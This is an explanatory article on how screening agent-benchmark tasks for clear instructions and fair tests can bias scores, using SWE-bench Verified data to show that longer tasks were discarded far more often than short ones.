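# Selection bias when filtering agent tasks for clarity and test validity

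## What a task screen does, and when it biases a benchmark

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks that researchers use to measure how well AI agents work. An agent here is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files or operate a web browser, read the results and continue for many steps. An agent's score is usually the percentage of tasks it completes.

Some tasks collected for a benchmark have instructions that leave out what a correct result would look like, and some have automatic tests that reject correct work. Many benchmark builders therefore screen their candidate tasks, which means reviewing them and discarding the faulty ones. When an agent fails a screened task, the failure is better evidence that the agent could not do the work. But if hard tasks fail the screen more often than easy ones, the remaining tasks are easier on average than the original set,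 and scores rise even though no agent has improved. Statisticians call this problem selection bias. It can also affect opinion polls, because the people who answer may differ from the people who don't.

### What a task consists of

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. A task usually has four parts: instructions, an environment in which the agent works, hidden tests that grade the result, and a reference solution (a known correct answer). SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of programming tasks, illustrates where these parts come from.

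Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from finished work on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Users file issues there to report bugs or request features. A developer with a fix submits a pull request, a set of changes to the code, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept it. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran each pull request's tests with and without the developer's fix, and kept it only if at least one test went from failing to passing and the software installed and ran without errors, which left 2,294 tasks.

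The instructions for each task are the text of the issue, which averages 195 words. The environment is the repository as it stood before the fix, typically thousands of files. The reference solution is the merged change, which edits about 33 lines on average. The tests that must go from failing to passing come from the same change. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) denotes the issue by $I$, the repository by $R$, the merged patch by $X^*$ and the set of tests by $T^*$. At least one test in $T^*$ fails on $R$ and passes on $R \circ X^*$, the repository with the patch applied.

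An agent receives $I$ and $R$ but never sees $X^*$ or $T^*$. After the agent edits the code, the benchmark's software runs two groups of tests, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains. The fail-to-pass tests check that the edit resolves the issue. The pass-to-pass tests, which also passed before the fix, check that the edit has not broken anything else. The agent gets credit only if every test in both groups passes.

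The user wrote the issue for maintainers who knew the project and could reply with questions, and the developer wrote the tests to check one particular patch. Reusing material that wasn't written as an exam makes it possible to assemble thousands of realistic tasks with little labour, but it also causes the tasks' faults.

### Unclear instructions and invalid tests

One SWE-bench task comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function accepts a setting called `copy` but ignores it, and asked whether they were missing something. It is hard to tell from that text whether the behaviour is a bug. OpenAI points out that the hidden test requires the function to issue a deprecation warning (a notice that a later version will remove the setting) in one exact wording, including version numbers. The developers settled on that wording in the pull request discussion,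 which the agent can't see. An agent would fail if it made the setting take effect, which is a reasonable reading of the complaint, or if it deprecated the setting in its own words.

The task is underspecified, meaning that its instructions leave out something the agent needs to know what a correct result is. Its test is also overly strict, meaning that it rejects correct work for lacking details the instructions never gave. OpenAI presents the case as an example of a bad test, but a builder could fix it either by adding the warning's text to the issue or by loosening the test. The two faults often occur together. Anthropic reports a simpler example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, where some instructions asked for a script without naming a file path, but the tests looked for the script at one particular path.

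Tests can also be too lenient. A low-coverage test checks too little and accepts incomplete or wrong work. Discarding tasks with overly strict tests tends to raise scores, while discarding tasks with low-coverage tests removes successes that agents had not earned.

A task is feasible, in the sense that matters for grading, if a correct solution can be reached from the information given and will pass the tests. A reference solution doesn't guarantee this. The merged scikit-learn change passes the scikit-learn test because the same pull request contains both, which proves that some patch passes but not that anyone could find one from the issue and the repository alone.

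*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sorts faults of this kind under two conditions, and its Agentic Benchmark Checklist lists checks for each. Task validity requires that a task be solvable if and only if the agent has the capability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Outcome validity requires that the grade correctly show whether the agent succeeded. If both conditions hold, an agent should pass the tests if and only if it has that capability.

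An underspecified task forces a capable agent to guess, and it may guess wrong, so the checklist puts its check for ambiguous tasks under task validity. A task also lacks task validity if an agent can pass without the skill being tested. τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and it counts the task as done if the booking database is unchanged at the end. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent that does nothing passes these tasks, even if it knows nothing about ticketing rules. Overly strict tests can reject correct work and low-coverage tests can accept incorrect work, so the checklist puts its check on the quality of test cases under outcome validity. The scikit-learn task would arguably fail both checks.

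### When a screen biases a score

A screen biases a score when a task's chance of passing the screen is correlated with an agent's chance of solving it. You can't tell whether this is the case just from how many tasks the screen removes or how careful the reviewers are, as the invented example below shows.

Suppose there are ten candidate tasks, five short and five long. An agent solves each short task 80% of the time and each long task 20% of the time when the instructions are clear and the tests are fair. One short task and three long ones are faulty, and the screen removes exactly those four.

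| | Tasks in the pool | Agent's chance on each, if the task is sound | Faulty | Pass the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 80% | 1 | 4 |
| Long | 5 | 20% | 3 | 2 |

The agent's expected score is 50% over all ten tasks. Six tasks pass the screen, four short ones at 80% and two long ones at 20%, so its expected score over those is 60%. The score rises by ten percentage points, even though the agent is the same and every rejection was correct, because the survival rate (the share of tasks of a given kind that pass) is 80% for short tasks and 40% for long ones. If two short and two long tasks had been faulty, the screen would still have removed four tasks, but the score would have stayed at 50%.

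The size of the error follows from an identity that Meng published in 2018 and that survey statisticians now use to diagnose bad polls. In the form that *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) gives it, with $N$ units in the population and $n$ in the sample,

$$\bar{Y}_n - \bar{Y}_N = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma .$$

For a benchmark, the left side is the average over the surviving tasks minus the average over the whole pool. On the right, $\rho$ is the correlation between surviving and being solved, the square root grows with the share of tasks the screen discards, and $\sigma$ is the spread of the agent's chances across the pool. In the invented example, these three factors are about 0.41, 0.82 and 0.30, and their product is the ten-point difference. The identity holds for any sample, random or not (*Nonprobability Samples for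 Small Area Estimation*, 2026), so it applies to a screen as well as a poll. With random selection, $\rho$ is zero on average because a unit's value then has no influence on whether it enters the sample (*Six Statistical Senses*, 2022).

Even if reviewers never look at any agent's results, $\rho$ will differ from zero when some feature of a task, such as its length, both lowers an agent's chance of success and makes a fault more likely.

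Because the formula includes $\sigma$, the bias depends on the agent as well as the screen. Suppose a second agent solves any sound task half the time, short or long. It ties with the first agent at 50% on all ten tasks. On the six that pass the screen, it still scores 50% but the first agent scores 60%, so the screen breaks the tie in the first agent's favor. An agent that solved every task, or none, would show no bias.

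Collecting more tasks under the same screen does not remove the bias. A thousand candidates in the same proportions would leave 600 survivors and the same 60%, with a narrower margin of error. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, demonstrate the effect on a set of chatbot conversations in which users had rated every response. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the rest, then estimated average satisfaction as though the samples were random. The error persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value much less often than 95% of the time. They add that nobody can check the selection from the selected data alone, so checking a benchmark's screen for bias requires some information about the rejected tasks. *RealSWE*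 (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of check for a pool of programming tasks that was cut down. It compares the kept and dropped tasks on how often models solved them, how large the reference solutions were and which repositories they came from.

Suppose no agent can pass the four faulty tasks as they stand. The agent's measured score on the unscreened ten is then 36%, and screening raises it to 60%. Repairing the four tasks instead of discarding them would have given 50%. So 14 points of the 24-point increase correct an error in the original benchmark, and the other ten come from the shift towards short tasks. Someone who sees only the two published scores cannot separate these effects.

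### What a score is meant to describe

Whether those ten points are a mistake depends on what the score is meant to measure. In *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, Binette and Reiter (2024) adopt the rule from clinical trial guidelines that a study must define what it is estimating, and they give examples of common evaluation methods that are likely to rank models in the wrong order. A screened benchmark has at least three possible target populations, meaning bodies of work that its score could be meant to describe.

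A reader may take the score to describe the original pool of ten candidate tasks, including the badly written ones. For that pool, 60% is too high, because the agent would complete half of the ten if they were all written clearly.

The score may instead describe only the well-specified part of the pool. The screen then introduces no bias, because the six remaining tasks are exactly the well-specified ones, and the agent's rate on them is 60%. This holds only if the reviewers reject no sound tasks. If they also rejected one of the two sound long tasks, perhaps because it took too much effort to follow, the score would rise to 68% and overstate performance even on clear, fairly tested work.

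The most ambitious reading is that the score describes real work at large. If real work had four long tasks for every short one, the agent would complete 32% of it, even with perfect instructions. The screened score would then be far too high, but so would the unscreened pool's 50%, because that pool is not a random sample of real work either. SWE-bench keeps roughly one in forty of the pull requests that Jimenez and colleagues collected, and it excludes any fix that came without tests, whatever its difficulty. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) maps tasks from 43 agent benchmarks onto US occupations and finds a similar bias across fields, with tasks concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of employment. The researchers attribute this to benchmark builders favouring fields where instructions are easy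 to state and results are easy to verify. A screen selects for the same properties, so it probably adds to an existing bias.

The US standards institute NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. The trade outlet Executive Gov explains the first as performance on a fixed set of questions and the second as an estimate for a broader population of similar questions. Neither measures performance on real work unless that work resembles the questions. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) argues that it makes no sense to call a benchmark generalizable without saying what it generalizes to. The same result may give strong grounds for a claim about further items made by the same rules and weak grounds for a claim about open-ended professional work. On this view, a builder who screens tasks can properly report the score as performance on clear, testable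 issues, but it is a mistake to read the score as the share of a programmer's job that an agent can do.

### Reliability and ecological validity

The reason to screen anyway is that it can make scores more reliable, so that equally good work is more likely to receive the same score. Anthropic's practical standard for a good task is that two experts, working independently, would reach the same pass or fail verdict. When instructions are ambiguous, two competent agents may read them differently, and the one whose reading happens to match the tests gets the credit, so the score depends partly on luck.

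Automatic tests are consistent in a narrower sense, since the scikit-learn test will fail the same patch every time. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that several agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, grade with a single fixed rule. There is no second rater to disagree with that rule, so measuring agreement between raters can't reveal that it is bad. The scikit-learn test doesn't treat different but equally good patches equally, and somebody has to read the task to notice that, which is why builders pay people to screen tasks.

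Screening tasks for clarity can reduce ecological validity, the degree to which test conditions resemble those in which the work is really done, because real requests are often unclear. Kim and colleagues compared what developers type to coding agents with the problem statements in benchmarks and found the real requests much sparser, along the lines of "Server crashes on empty input, fix it." Many such requests would fail a strict clarity screen, even though the people who send them expect results. The problem can remain even when a benchmark is built from real usage. *RealClawBench* (2026) draws its tasks from actual sessions between developers and agents, but filters them mostly for reproducibility and verification. A session has to show clearly enough what the user wanted, and an automatic check of the result has to be plausible. Each requirement makes the grades more dependable but the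 tasks slightly less representative of what users asked for.

Still, keeping unclear tasks does not by itself make a benchmark realistic. A programmer with a vague issue can ask the person who filed it, or propose a fix and hear what the maintainers think. The developers on the scikit-learn issue settled the wording of the warning by discussing it. SWE-bench gives an agent the vague issue without the discussion, and grades it on whether its fix matches what the developers decided.

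## SWE-bench difficulty before and after screening

Measuring how screening changes difficulty requires rating every candidate task before discarding any. OpenAI did this in August 2024, when it screened SWE-bench and released 500 of the surviving tasks as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 because models had seen the tasks in training and an audit had found faulty tests in tasks that models kept failing. The 2024 ratings are still the best data on how screening changes difficulty, since they cover the rejected tasks as well as the ones that passed.

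### How the screen worked

OpenAI drew 1,699 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks at random and recruited 93 software developers experienced in Python to review them. Its engineers first carefully labelled 50 tasks, and every developer had to pass a test built from those 50 before starting. The developers did not necessarily know the projects already, but they had time to learn each codebase. Three developers reviewed each task separately.

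OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* describes the form annotators filled in. Annotators first read only the issue text, without following its links or reading the discussion below it. They rated the text while imagining themselves as experienced engineers who had the whole codebase but couldn't ask anyone for clarification. They then studied the reference solution and the hidden tests, and judged whether every reasonable solution would pass. Both ratings ran from 0 to 3.

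| Severity | Issue text | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clear what a successful solution requires | Accept all possible solutions |
| 1 | Some blanks, but one sensible reading | Accept most correct solutions, may miss unusual ones |
| 2 | Vague, unclear what success would look like | May reject perfectly reasonable solutions |
| 3 | Almost impossible to understand without more information | Too narrow, too broad, or aimed at something else |

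The form gives the scikit-learn task about the ignored `copy` setting as the model example of a 2 for the issue text and a 3 for the tests. Annotators had to justify each rating in at least 100 characters. They also estimated how long the fix would take, gave their confidence, and said whether the task had any other major fault.

The question about tests focused on whether they would reject correct solutions. Annotators could report a low-coverage test as another major fault, but the form had no separate rating for it. The screen was therefore better at finding faults that lower scores than faults that raise them.

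OpenAI then took the most severe of the three ratings on each question. It discarded a task if either result was 2 or higher, or if any annotator had reported another major fault, so one annotator could remove a task even if the other two disagreed. The rule flagged 38.3% of the tasks for their instructions and 61.1% for their tests. Together with the other faults, it removed 68.3%. At least 31.1% of the tasks were flagged for both instructions and tests, because the two rates add up to 99.4% and no more than 68.3% of the tasks can have either flag. So at least four in five of the tasks with flagged instructions also had flagged tests.

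### How many of the rejections were mistakes

Filtering tasks by the harshest of three annotators' opinions will remove many sound tasks. If each annotator independently flagged 10% of sound tasks by mistake, 27% of sound tasks would be rejected. OpenAI called its filtering "likely to be overzealous" but accepted this because it wanted to be confident about the tasks that remained.

The annotators disagreed a lot. In *SPICE*, Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Alpha was 0.24 for the clarity of the issue and 0.41 for the tests, well below the 0.67 or so that researchers usually want before they rely on labels. The team then had seven software engineering researchers apply the same rubric to 840 tasks from another collection, with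 two researchers per task and weekly meetings to discuss disagreements. Their agreement never reached that threshold either, and it tended to be worse on projects they didn't know. The 2024 annotators' low agreement was therefore probably due more to the difficulty of the judgement than to carelessness.

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), which presents an automated reviewer for such tasks, reuses the public annotations and keeps the cases where all three annotators agreed. After some manual cleaning, there were only 61 tasks whose instructions all three judged inadequate, compared with about 650 (38.3%) flagged by at least one annotator. All three flagged the tests in 321 tasks, compared with roughly 1,040 flagged by at least one.

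Even many mistaken rejections would leave the mix of short and long tasks unchanged if they removed both at the same rate.

### The change in difficulty

Oliva and colleagues note that the time estimates played no part in deciding which tasks to reject. OpenAI used them only to choose the final 500 tasks from the roughly 539 that passed the screen. It included as many tasks estimated at over an hour as it could, then filled the remaining places at random from the shorter ones.

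*SWE-bench Multimodal* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) reports the resulting distributions for comparison with its own benchmark of JavaScript tasks. It also gives figures for SWE-bench Lite, a subset that its makers chose to be easier.

| Estimated time to fix | SWE-bench, before the screen (1,699 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | SWE-bench Lite (231 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 24.5% | 38.8% | 37.7% |
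| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 53.3% | 52.2% | 56.3% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 19.4% | 8.4% | 6.1% |
| Over 4 hours | 2.8% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

After screening for clarity and fair tests, the share of tasks that take over an hour fell from 22.2% to 9.0%. The screened set is close in difficulty to a subset that was made easier on purpose, even though a step after the screen favoured long tasks. GPT-4o's best score was about twice as high on the screened set as on the original, and the shift towards short tasks may be one cause.

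SWE-bench had few long tasks even before annotators screened it. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) argue that small fixes dominate because of both stages of selection. In their view, collecting only merged changes that came with new tests favoured small, isolated bugs, and the human review then removed loosely scoped issues that an engineer with more context might have solved. The table shows only the effect of the human review, because nobody has estimated times for the tens of thousands of pull requests that never became tasks.

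The survival rates below are calculated from the published percentages. For the two shorter groups, the calculation scales up the number of tasks in SWE-bench Verified to account for the 39 tasks that survived screening but were left out of the final selection.

| Estimated time to fix | Before the screen | Passed the screen | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 416 | 211 | 51% |
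| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 906 | 283 | 31% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 330 | 42 | 13% |
| Over 4 hours | 48 | 3 | 6% |

About 45 of the 377 tasks over an hour (12%) survived screening, compared with about 494 of the 1,322 shorter tasks (37%). This gap is very unlikely to be chance, since its standard error is about two percentage points. The survival rate falls with each step up in task length, although the last drop rests on only three survivors and could easily be chance. If tasks over an hour had survived at the overall rate of 32%, about 120 would have remained.

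These figures assume that "as many as possible" meant every surviving task over an hour. The raw annotations are public, so anyone can replace the estimate with an exact count, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the assumption. Even if all 39 of the omitted tasks had been long ones, 84 of 377 would have passed the screen, or 22%, against 455 of 1,322 shorter ones, or 34%. The true gap therefore lies somewhere between 12 and 25 points, and the wording of the selection rule suggests that it is near the top of that range. (There is also a small mismatch in the published numbers. OpenAI counts 196 tasks under 15 minutes in the final set, while 38.8% of 500 is 194. Both sources give 45 tasks over an hour.)

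### Whether the time labels include ambiguity

The calculation would be circular if annotators had rated tasks as long because they were unclear. The same lack of clarity would then cause both the long labels and the failures at screening, so the survival rates would not be evidence that screening removes harder tasks more often.

OpenAI asked annotators to estimate how long an experienced engineer who had spent a few hours with the codebase would need to understand the problem, find a solution and write the code. If the issue was too ambiguous to solve, annotators could assume that somebody had clarified what was wanted and left the engineer to work out how to do it. The label is therefore meant to describe difficulty in the sense used here, the effort a task takes once its goal is clear.

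The note probably doesn't keep vagueness from affecting the time estimates entirely. It applies only to issues too ambiguous to solve "at all", so an annotator could reasonably have added time for an issue that was merely vague. There is some evidence that raters do this. Yang and colleagues had three annotators label 100 JavaScript tasks with the same four time categories, and the annotators said afterwards that detailed descriptions and code for reproducing a bug had inclined them to lower their estimates. The paper's list of assumptions for those annotators does not include the one about a clarified issue, so the effect may be smaller in the SWE-bench labels. A good description can also make a task actually quicker to complete, by pointing to the faulty code.

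Counting changed lines is a better check than using annotators' estimates of size, because ambiguous wording can't inflate a line count. In the unanimous cases that *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* collected, the reference solutions averaged 74 changed lines for underspecified tasks and 26 for well-specified ones. The difference was larger when tasks were grouped by test quality, with an average of 78 lines where annotators judged the tests inadequate and 14 where they judged them adequate. Tasks with bigger fixes did therefore fail screening more often, though a few very large patches may account for much of the difference in these averages.

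*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* reports the opposite pattern for Multi-SWE-bench, a similar benchmark in seven other programming languages. Underspecified tasks there averaged 98 changed lines against 140 for well-specified ones, and tasks with inadequate tests averaged 109 against 134. Even in the Python data, no single surface feature, such as patch length, separated sound tasks from faulty ones well. The SWE-bench result is therefore good evidence about that benchmark but weaker evidence about screening in general.

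### How accurate the labels are

The time labels are annotators' subjective estimates, made as a secondary part of a review that took roughly 20 minutes. Annotators had already studied the reference solution, which can make a fix look quicker than it would be for someone who still had to find it.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, checked the time labels on six SWE-bench Verified tasks by having contractors fix the issues. The two tasks labelled "1 to 4 hours" each took between two and three hours. The four labelled "under 15 minutes" took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, so three of those labels were too low.

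Some of this gap comes from how well the engineers knew the code. The label refers to an engineer who already knows the codebase a little. In a separate experiment on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. Brand and Denain conclude that the labels are too optimistic, but they caution that six issues are about 1% of the benchmark and that METR did not specify how well its engineers knew the projects.

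Brand and Denain also note that the labels agree well with the size of the reference solution. Fixes rated under 15 minutes change 5 lines on average, those rated up to an hour change 14, and those rated one to four hours change 50. This agreement is limited evidence that the time estimates are accurate, because annotators could see the patch and the form gave "editing multiple files" and "changing >100 lines of code" as examples for the longer categories. The labels are probably more useful as a rough ranking of tasks by amount of work than as estimates in minutes.

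A rough ranking is enough for comparing survival rates. If annotators put some tasks on the wrong side of the one-hour line for reasons unrelated to the tasks' faults, the two groups became more alike, and the true gap is wider than the one between 12% and 37%. Errors would exaggerate the gap only if annotators gave longer estimates to faulty tasks than to sound tasks of the same real length, which is the leak described above. METR's timings don't show how common that was, because all six issues came from SWE-bench Verified and nobody has timed engineers on the rejected tasks.

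The errors matter more for uses that need actual minutes. Kwa and colleagues measure an agent's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the agent has a 50% chance of completing it. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 0.8 minutes with the SWE-bench labels and 6.4 minutes on METR's own timed tasks. The stronger model o1 had a horizon of 51 minutes with the labels and 39 minutes on METR's tasks. Labels that are too low for easy tasks make weak models look weaker than they are, which makes progress look faster. The horizon doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified but about every 143 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024, and the researchers suggest the labels as a possible reason.

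### What 45 long tasks can measure

Even with perfect labels, SWE-bench Verified could give only a blurred picture of how agents do on long work. If an agent's true success rate on such tasks is $p$, its measured rate over $n$ independent tasks has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

If an agent solves half of the 45 long tasks, the standard error is 7.5 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from about 35% to 65%. If long and shorter tasks had survived screening at the same rate, 120 long tasks would have remained and the standard error would have been 4.6 points. At the same solve rate, the standard error on the 455 shorter tasks is 2.3 points.

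The 45 tasks can therefore show that one agent solves long tasks far more often than another, say 60% of the time against 20%. They can't reliably distinguish 60% from 50%, since the standard error of that difference is about 10 percentage points if the two results are independent. Running both agents on the same tasks helps somewhat, because luck in the choice of tasks then affects both. But 45 tasks from a few projects carry less information than 45 unrelated ones. Brand and Denain found that nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, a web framework, and more than 80% from five projects.

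Long tasks also have little weight in the overall score. An agent that solved every task under an hour and failed every longer one would score 91%. If an agent went from solving 20% of the long tasks to 60%, a large gain in ability, its overall score would rise by 3.6 points.

Only three of the 500 tasks are estimated to take more than four hours. With so few tasks, the standard error of an agent's solve rate is 29 percentage points if its true rate is 50%. An agent with a true rate of 37% would have about a one in twenty chance of solving all three.

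## Why longer tasks fail a clarity and test screen more often

About 12% of the tasks longer than an hour passed OpenAI's 2024 screen, compared with 37% of the shorter ones. Part of the gap exists because longer tasks have more places where something can be missing. The reviewers and the rule that combined their ratings also contributed, so a different rule would probably have kept more of the long tasks from the same pool.

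### More requirements, more gaps

A larger task asks for more, and its author can forget to state any part of it. Suppose a task has $k$ requirements, each has a probability $q$ of being clean (clear in the instructions and fair in the tests), and reviewers reject the task if even one is not. If the requirements are independent of each other,

$$P(\text{task survives}) = q^k .$$

At $q = 0.9$, a task with three requirements passes the screen 73% of the time, and a task with ten passes 35% of the time. Whoever wrote the longer task was just as careful but had more chances to make a mistake.

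*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an underspecified prompt in the same all-or-nothing way, as one with at least one ambiguous requirement. It found such prompts in 29 of the 113 tasks (26%) in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks that its builders wrote from scratch and reviewed. One task asks for a program to accept output destinations such as `csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv`, with a colon between the format and the file name. The prompt doesn't make clear what should happen if the file name also contains a colon. The reference solution handles that case, but many agents' patches don't. If every task had ten requirements, even careful writers who got 97% of them right would produce a 26% failure rate.

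The model can also reproduce the SWE-bench figures, where survival fell from 51% for tasks under 15 minutes to 31%, 13% and 6% in the three longer groups. It does so with a constant $q$ if tasks in those groups have about 1.7, 3 and 4 times as many requirements as the shortest ones. Those multiples are plausible, since fixes rated at one to four hours change about ten times as many lines as fixes rated under 15 minutes. But anything that makes rejection more likely as tasks get longer would produce a similar curve, so the fit doesn't show that the number of requirements causes the decline.

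The independence assumption is probably wrong, because people who explain one requirement clearly tend to explain the others clearly too. Suppose half of all task writers get each requirement right 99% of the time and the other half 81% of the time, which still averages 90%. Then 75% of three-requirement tasks and 51% of ten-requirement tasks pass the screen. The gap is 24 percentage points, compared with 38 under independence.

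Rejection rates vary by project as well as by author. For *MobileDev-Bench*, Fakorede, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) reviewed 541 tasks from mobile apps for clear instructions and suitable tests. They rejected 56 of the 140 tasks from WordPress's Android app but none of the 51 from the chat app Zulip. The surviving Zulip tasks had larger fixes, averaging 255 changed lines against 175 for WordPress, so the difference between projects outweighed any effect of size.

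Task size should also matter less when larger tasks have longer descriptions. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* found that, among the Python tasks on which all reviewers agreed, the underspecified ones had larger fixes but shorter descriptions (an average of 156 words, against 202 for the well-specified ones). In Multi-SWE-bench, the well-specified tasks had both larger fixes and longer descriptions (184 words against 116), which may be why tasks with large fixes did not fail more often there.

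### Tests that encode one developer's choices

The scikit-learn task about the ignored `copy` setting shows how many choices a single test can contain. OpenAI reproduces the warning that the hidden test requires, which dates the deprecation to version 0.22 and the removal to version 0.24. The issue concerns one argument of one function, but an agent has to meet about five requirements it can't see: deprecate the setting instead of making it work, issue the same class of warning, name the same two versions and word the message identically.

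Even when an issue clearly states the required change, the test can check for details the issue doesn't give. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* describes a task from the web framework Django whose issue is a request to deprecate the template filter `length_is`. The test checks the exact wording of the deprecation warning, which isn't in the issue, and human annotators judged the test inadequate.

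A larger change usually adds new functions, and its tests often call them by name. One task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, is to show type hints in generated diagrams. The developer wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it. OpenAI points out that many valid solutions lack a function of that name and fail with an import error before the tests check any behaviour.

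This problem is worse in compiled languages such as Java and Kotlin, where one unknown name can stop a whole test file from compiling. In MobileDev-Bench, 348 of the 407 surviving tasks have tests that did not exist or could not run before the fix. That count includes tasks whose tests were simply new as well as tasks whose tests use names that only the fix introduces, so it is an upper limit on the number of tasks with this problem.

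Sometimes the tests cover work that the instructions leave out entirely. A task from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, concerns a function called `nthroot_mod`. The function looks for whole numbers $x$ that satisfy

$$x^n \equiv a \pmod p ,$$

meaning that $x^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $p$. The issue reports that the function misses a root. If $p$ divides $a$, then $x = 0$ is a solution, but the function doesn't return it. The user's example has $a = 17 \times 17$, $n = 5$ and $p = 17$, where both sides leave a remainder of zero.

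The developer's pull request, number 18199, fixed this issue and two others, and it also made the function work for composite moduli (values of $p$ that aren't prime). The hidden tests cover all three issues, but the instructions describe only the missing root. According to OpenAI, models often implement the fix they were asked for and then fail the tests for the other two issues.

A pull request that closes three issues is likely to be larger than one that closes a single issue, so this fault should be more common among large changes. Bundled fixes also complicate the comparison of sizes because, unlike vague wording, they add lines to the reference solution. The task then looks long because the solution includes work that nobody asked the agent to do. An annotator who had just read the whole patch might also have given the task a longer time estimate, even though the form asked only about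 the problem in the issue.

### Missing information or missing expertise

The SymPy task is in SWE-bench Verified, so three reviewers had let it through. Reviewers can also reject a clear task because they mistake their own unfamiliarity with a project for a gap in the instructions. OpenAI's annotators, who did not necessarily know the projects, had to judge each issue as if nobody could clarify it. A newcomer might see several possible readings of a terse request that a maintainer would understand from experience. A long task usually involves more of the codebase, which gives a newcomer more chances to make this mistake.

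The annotations can't show how often that happened, because no maintainers rated the same tasks. Studies of agreement between raters do show that the judgement is hard, and Oliva and colleagues found it especially hard on unfamiliar projects. For *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026), two of its authors marked which kinds of information each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified issues contains. Their median Cohen's kappa across the kinds of information was 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their task should have been easier than the original screening, because all of these issues had already passed OpenAI's screen and it ought to be easier to say what a text contains than what it lacks.

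*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* offers some evidence that experience reduces wrong rejections, although its reviewer is a language model. Its system, ExLabel, stores lessons from tasks that humans have already labelled and looks up the most relevant ones for each new task. In a comparison using one model, adding these lessons cut the share of well-specified tasks wrongly flagged from 5.7% to 2.5% in Python, and from 20.3% to 5.9% in seven other languages. But the lessons are about how to apply the rubric, not about a particular project. They also increased wrong rejections of tests. Without them, the model flagged few tests, good or bad; with them, it caught far more bad tests but wrongly flagged 21% to 30% of the good ones.

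Before testing ExLabel, two of its developers checked the human labels and found many tasks that annotators had wrongly passed. They started with the tasks on which all annotators agreed and looked for instructions that put key information behind an external link and tests that require an exact error message that isn't in the issue. They removed 34 Python tasks from the clarity data and 148 from the test data, including any they couldn't agree on. The 148 were 22% of the tasks whose tests all three annotators had passed. In Multi-SWE-bench, the share was 23%.

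Some of these corrections are doubtful, and one shows how easily missing expertise can be mistaken for missing information. The paper's example of a wrongly passed test comes from a Django issue about commands that print a raw error trace instead of a readable message. The test expects a line ending in "invalid int value: 'twelve'", which the issue doesn't mention. But Python's standard argument parser, which the issue does mention, produces that text. A fix that copies the missing settings to the subcommand's parser would print it without the agent having to write it. A reviewer would pass the test if they knew the parser, but would otherwise think the string was arbitrary.

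The paper's example of an issue that annotators wrongly passed comes from the plotting library Matplotlib and depends largely on a screenshot. OpenAI had told its annotators to assume that embedded images would be visible, so passing the issue was at least defensible.

The check looked only for tasks that annotators had wrongly passed, so it doesn't show how many sound tasks they rejected. Reviewers' mistakes also may not always count against long tasks. A long test file gives a reviewer more code to misunderstand, but also more places to overlook a real fault. Of the possible reasons for the gap, reviewers' lack of expertise has the least direct evidence.

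### When one objection is enough

OpenAI's rule let any one of three annotators remove a task, which widens the gap in survival between long and short tasks. Suppose each annotator independently flags 28% of short tasks and 51% of long ones, the rates that would produce the observed survival rates of 37% and 12%. One annotator keeps 72% of the short tasks and 49% of the long ones, so long tasks survive 0.68 times as often. Because a task has to pass all three annotators, the ratio falls to $0.68^3$, or about 0.32.

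The same three annotators would give very different results under other rules.

| Rule for rejecting a task | Short tasks kept | Long tasks kept | Long survival relative to short |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator decides | 72% | 49% | 0.68 |
| Any one of three objects | 37% | 12% | 0.32 |
| At least two of three object | 81% | 49% | 0.60 |
| All three object | 98% | 87% | 0.89 |

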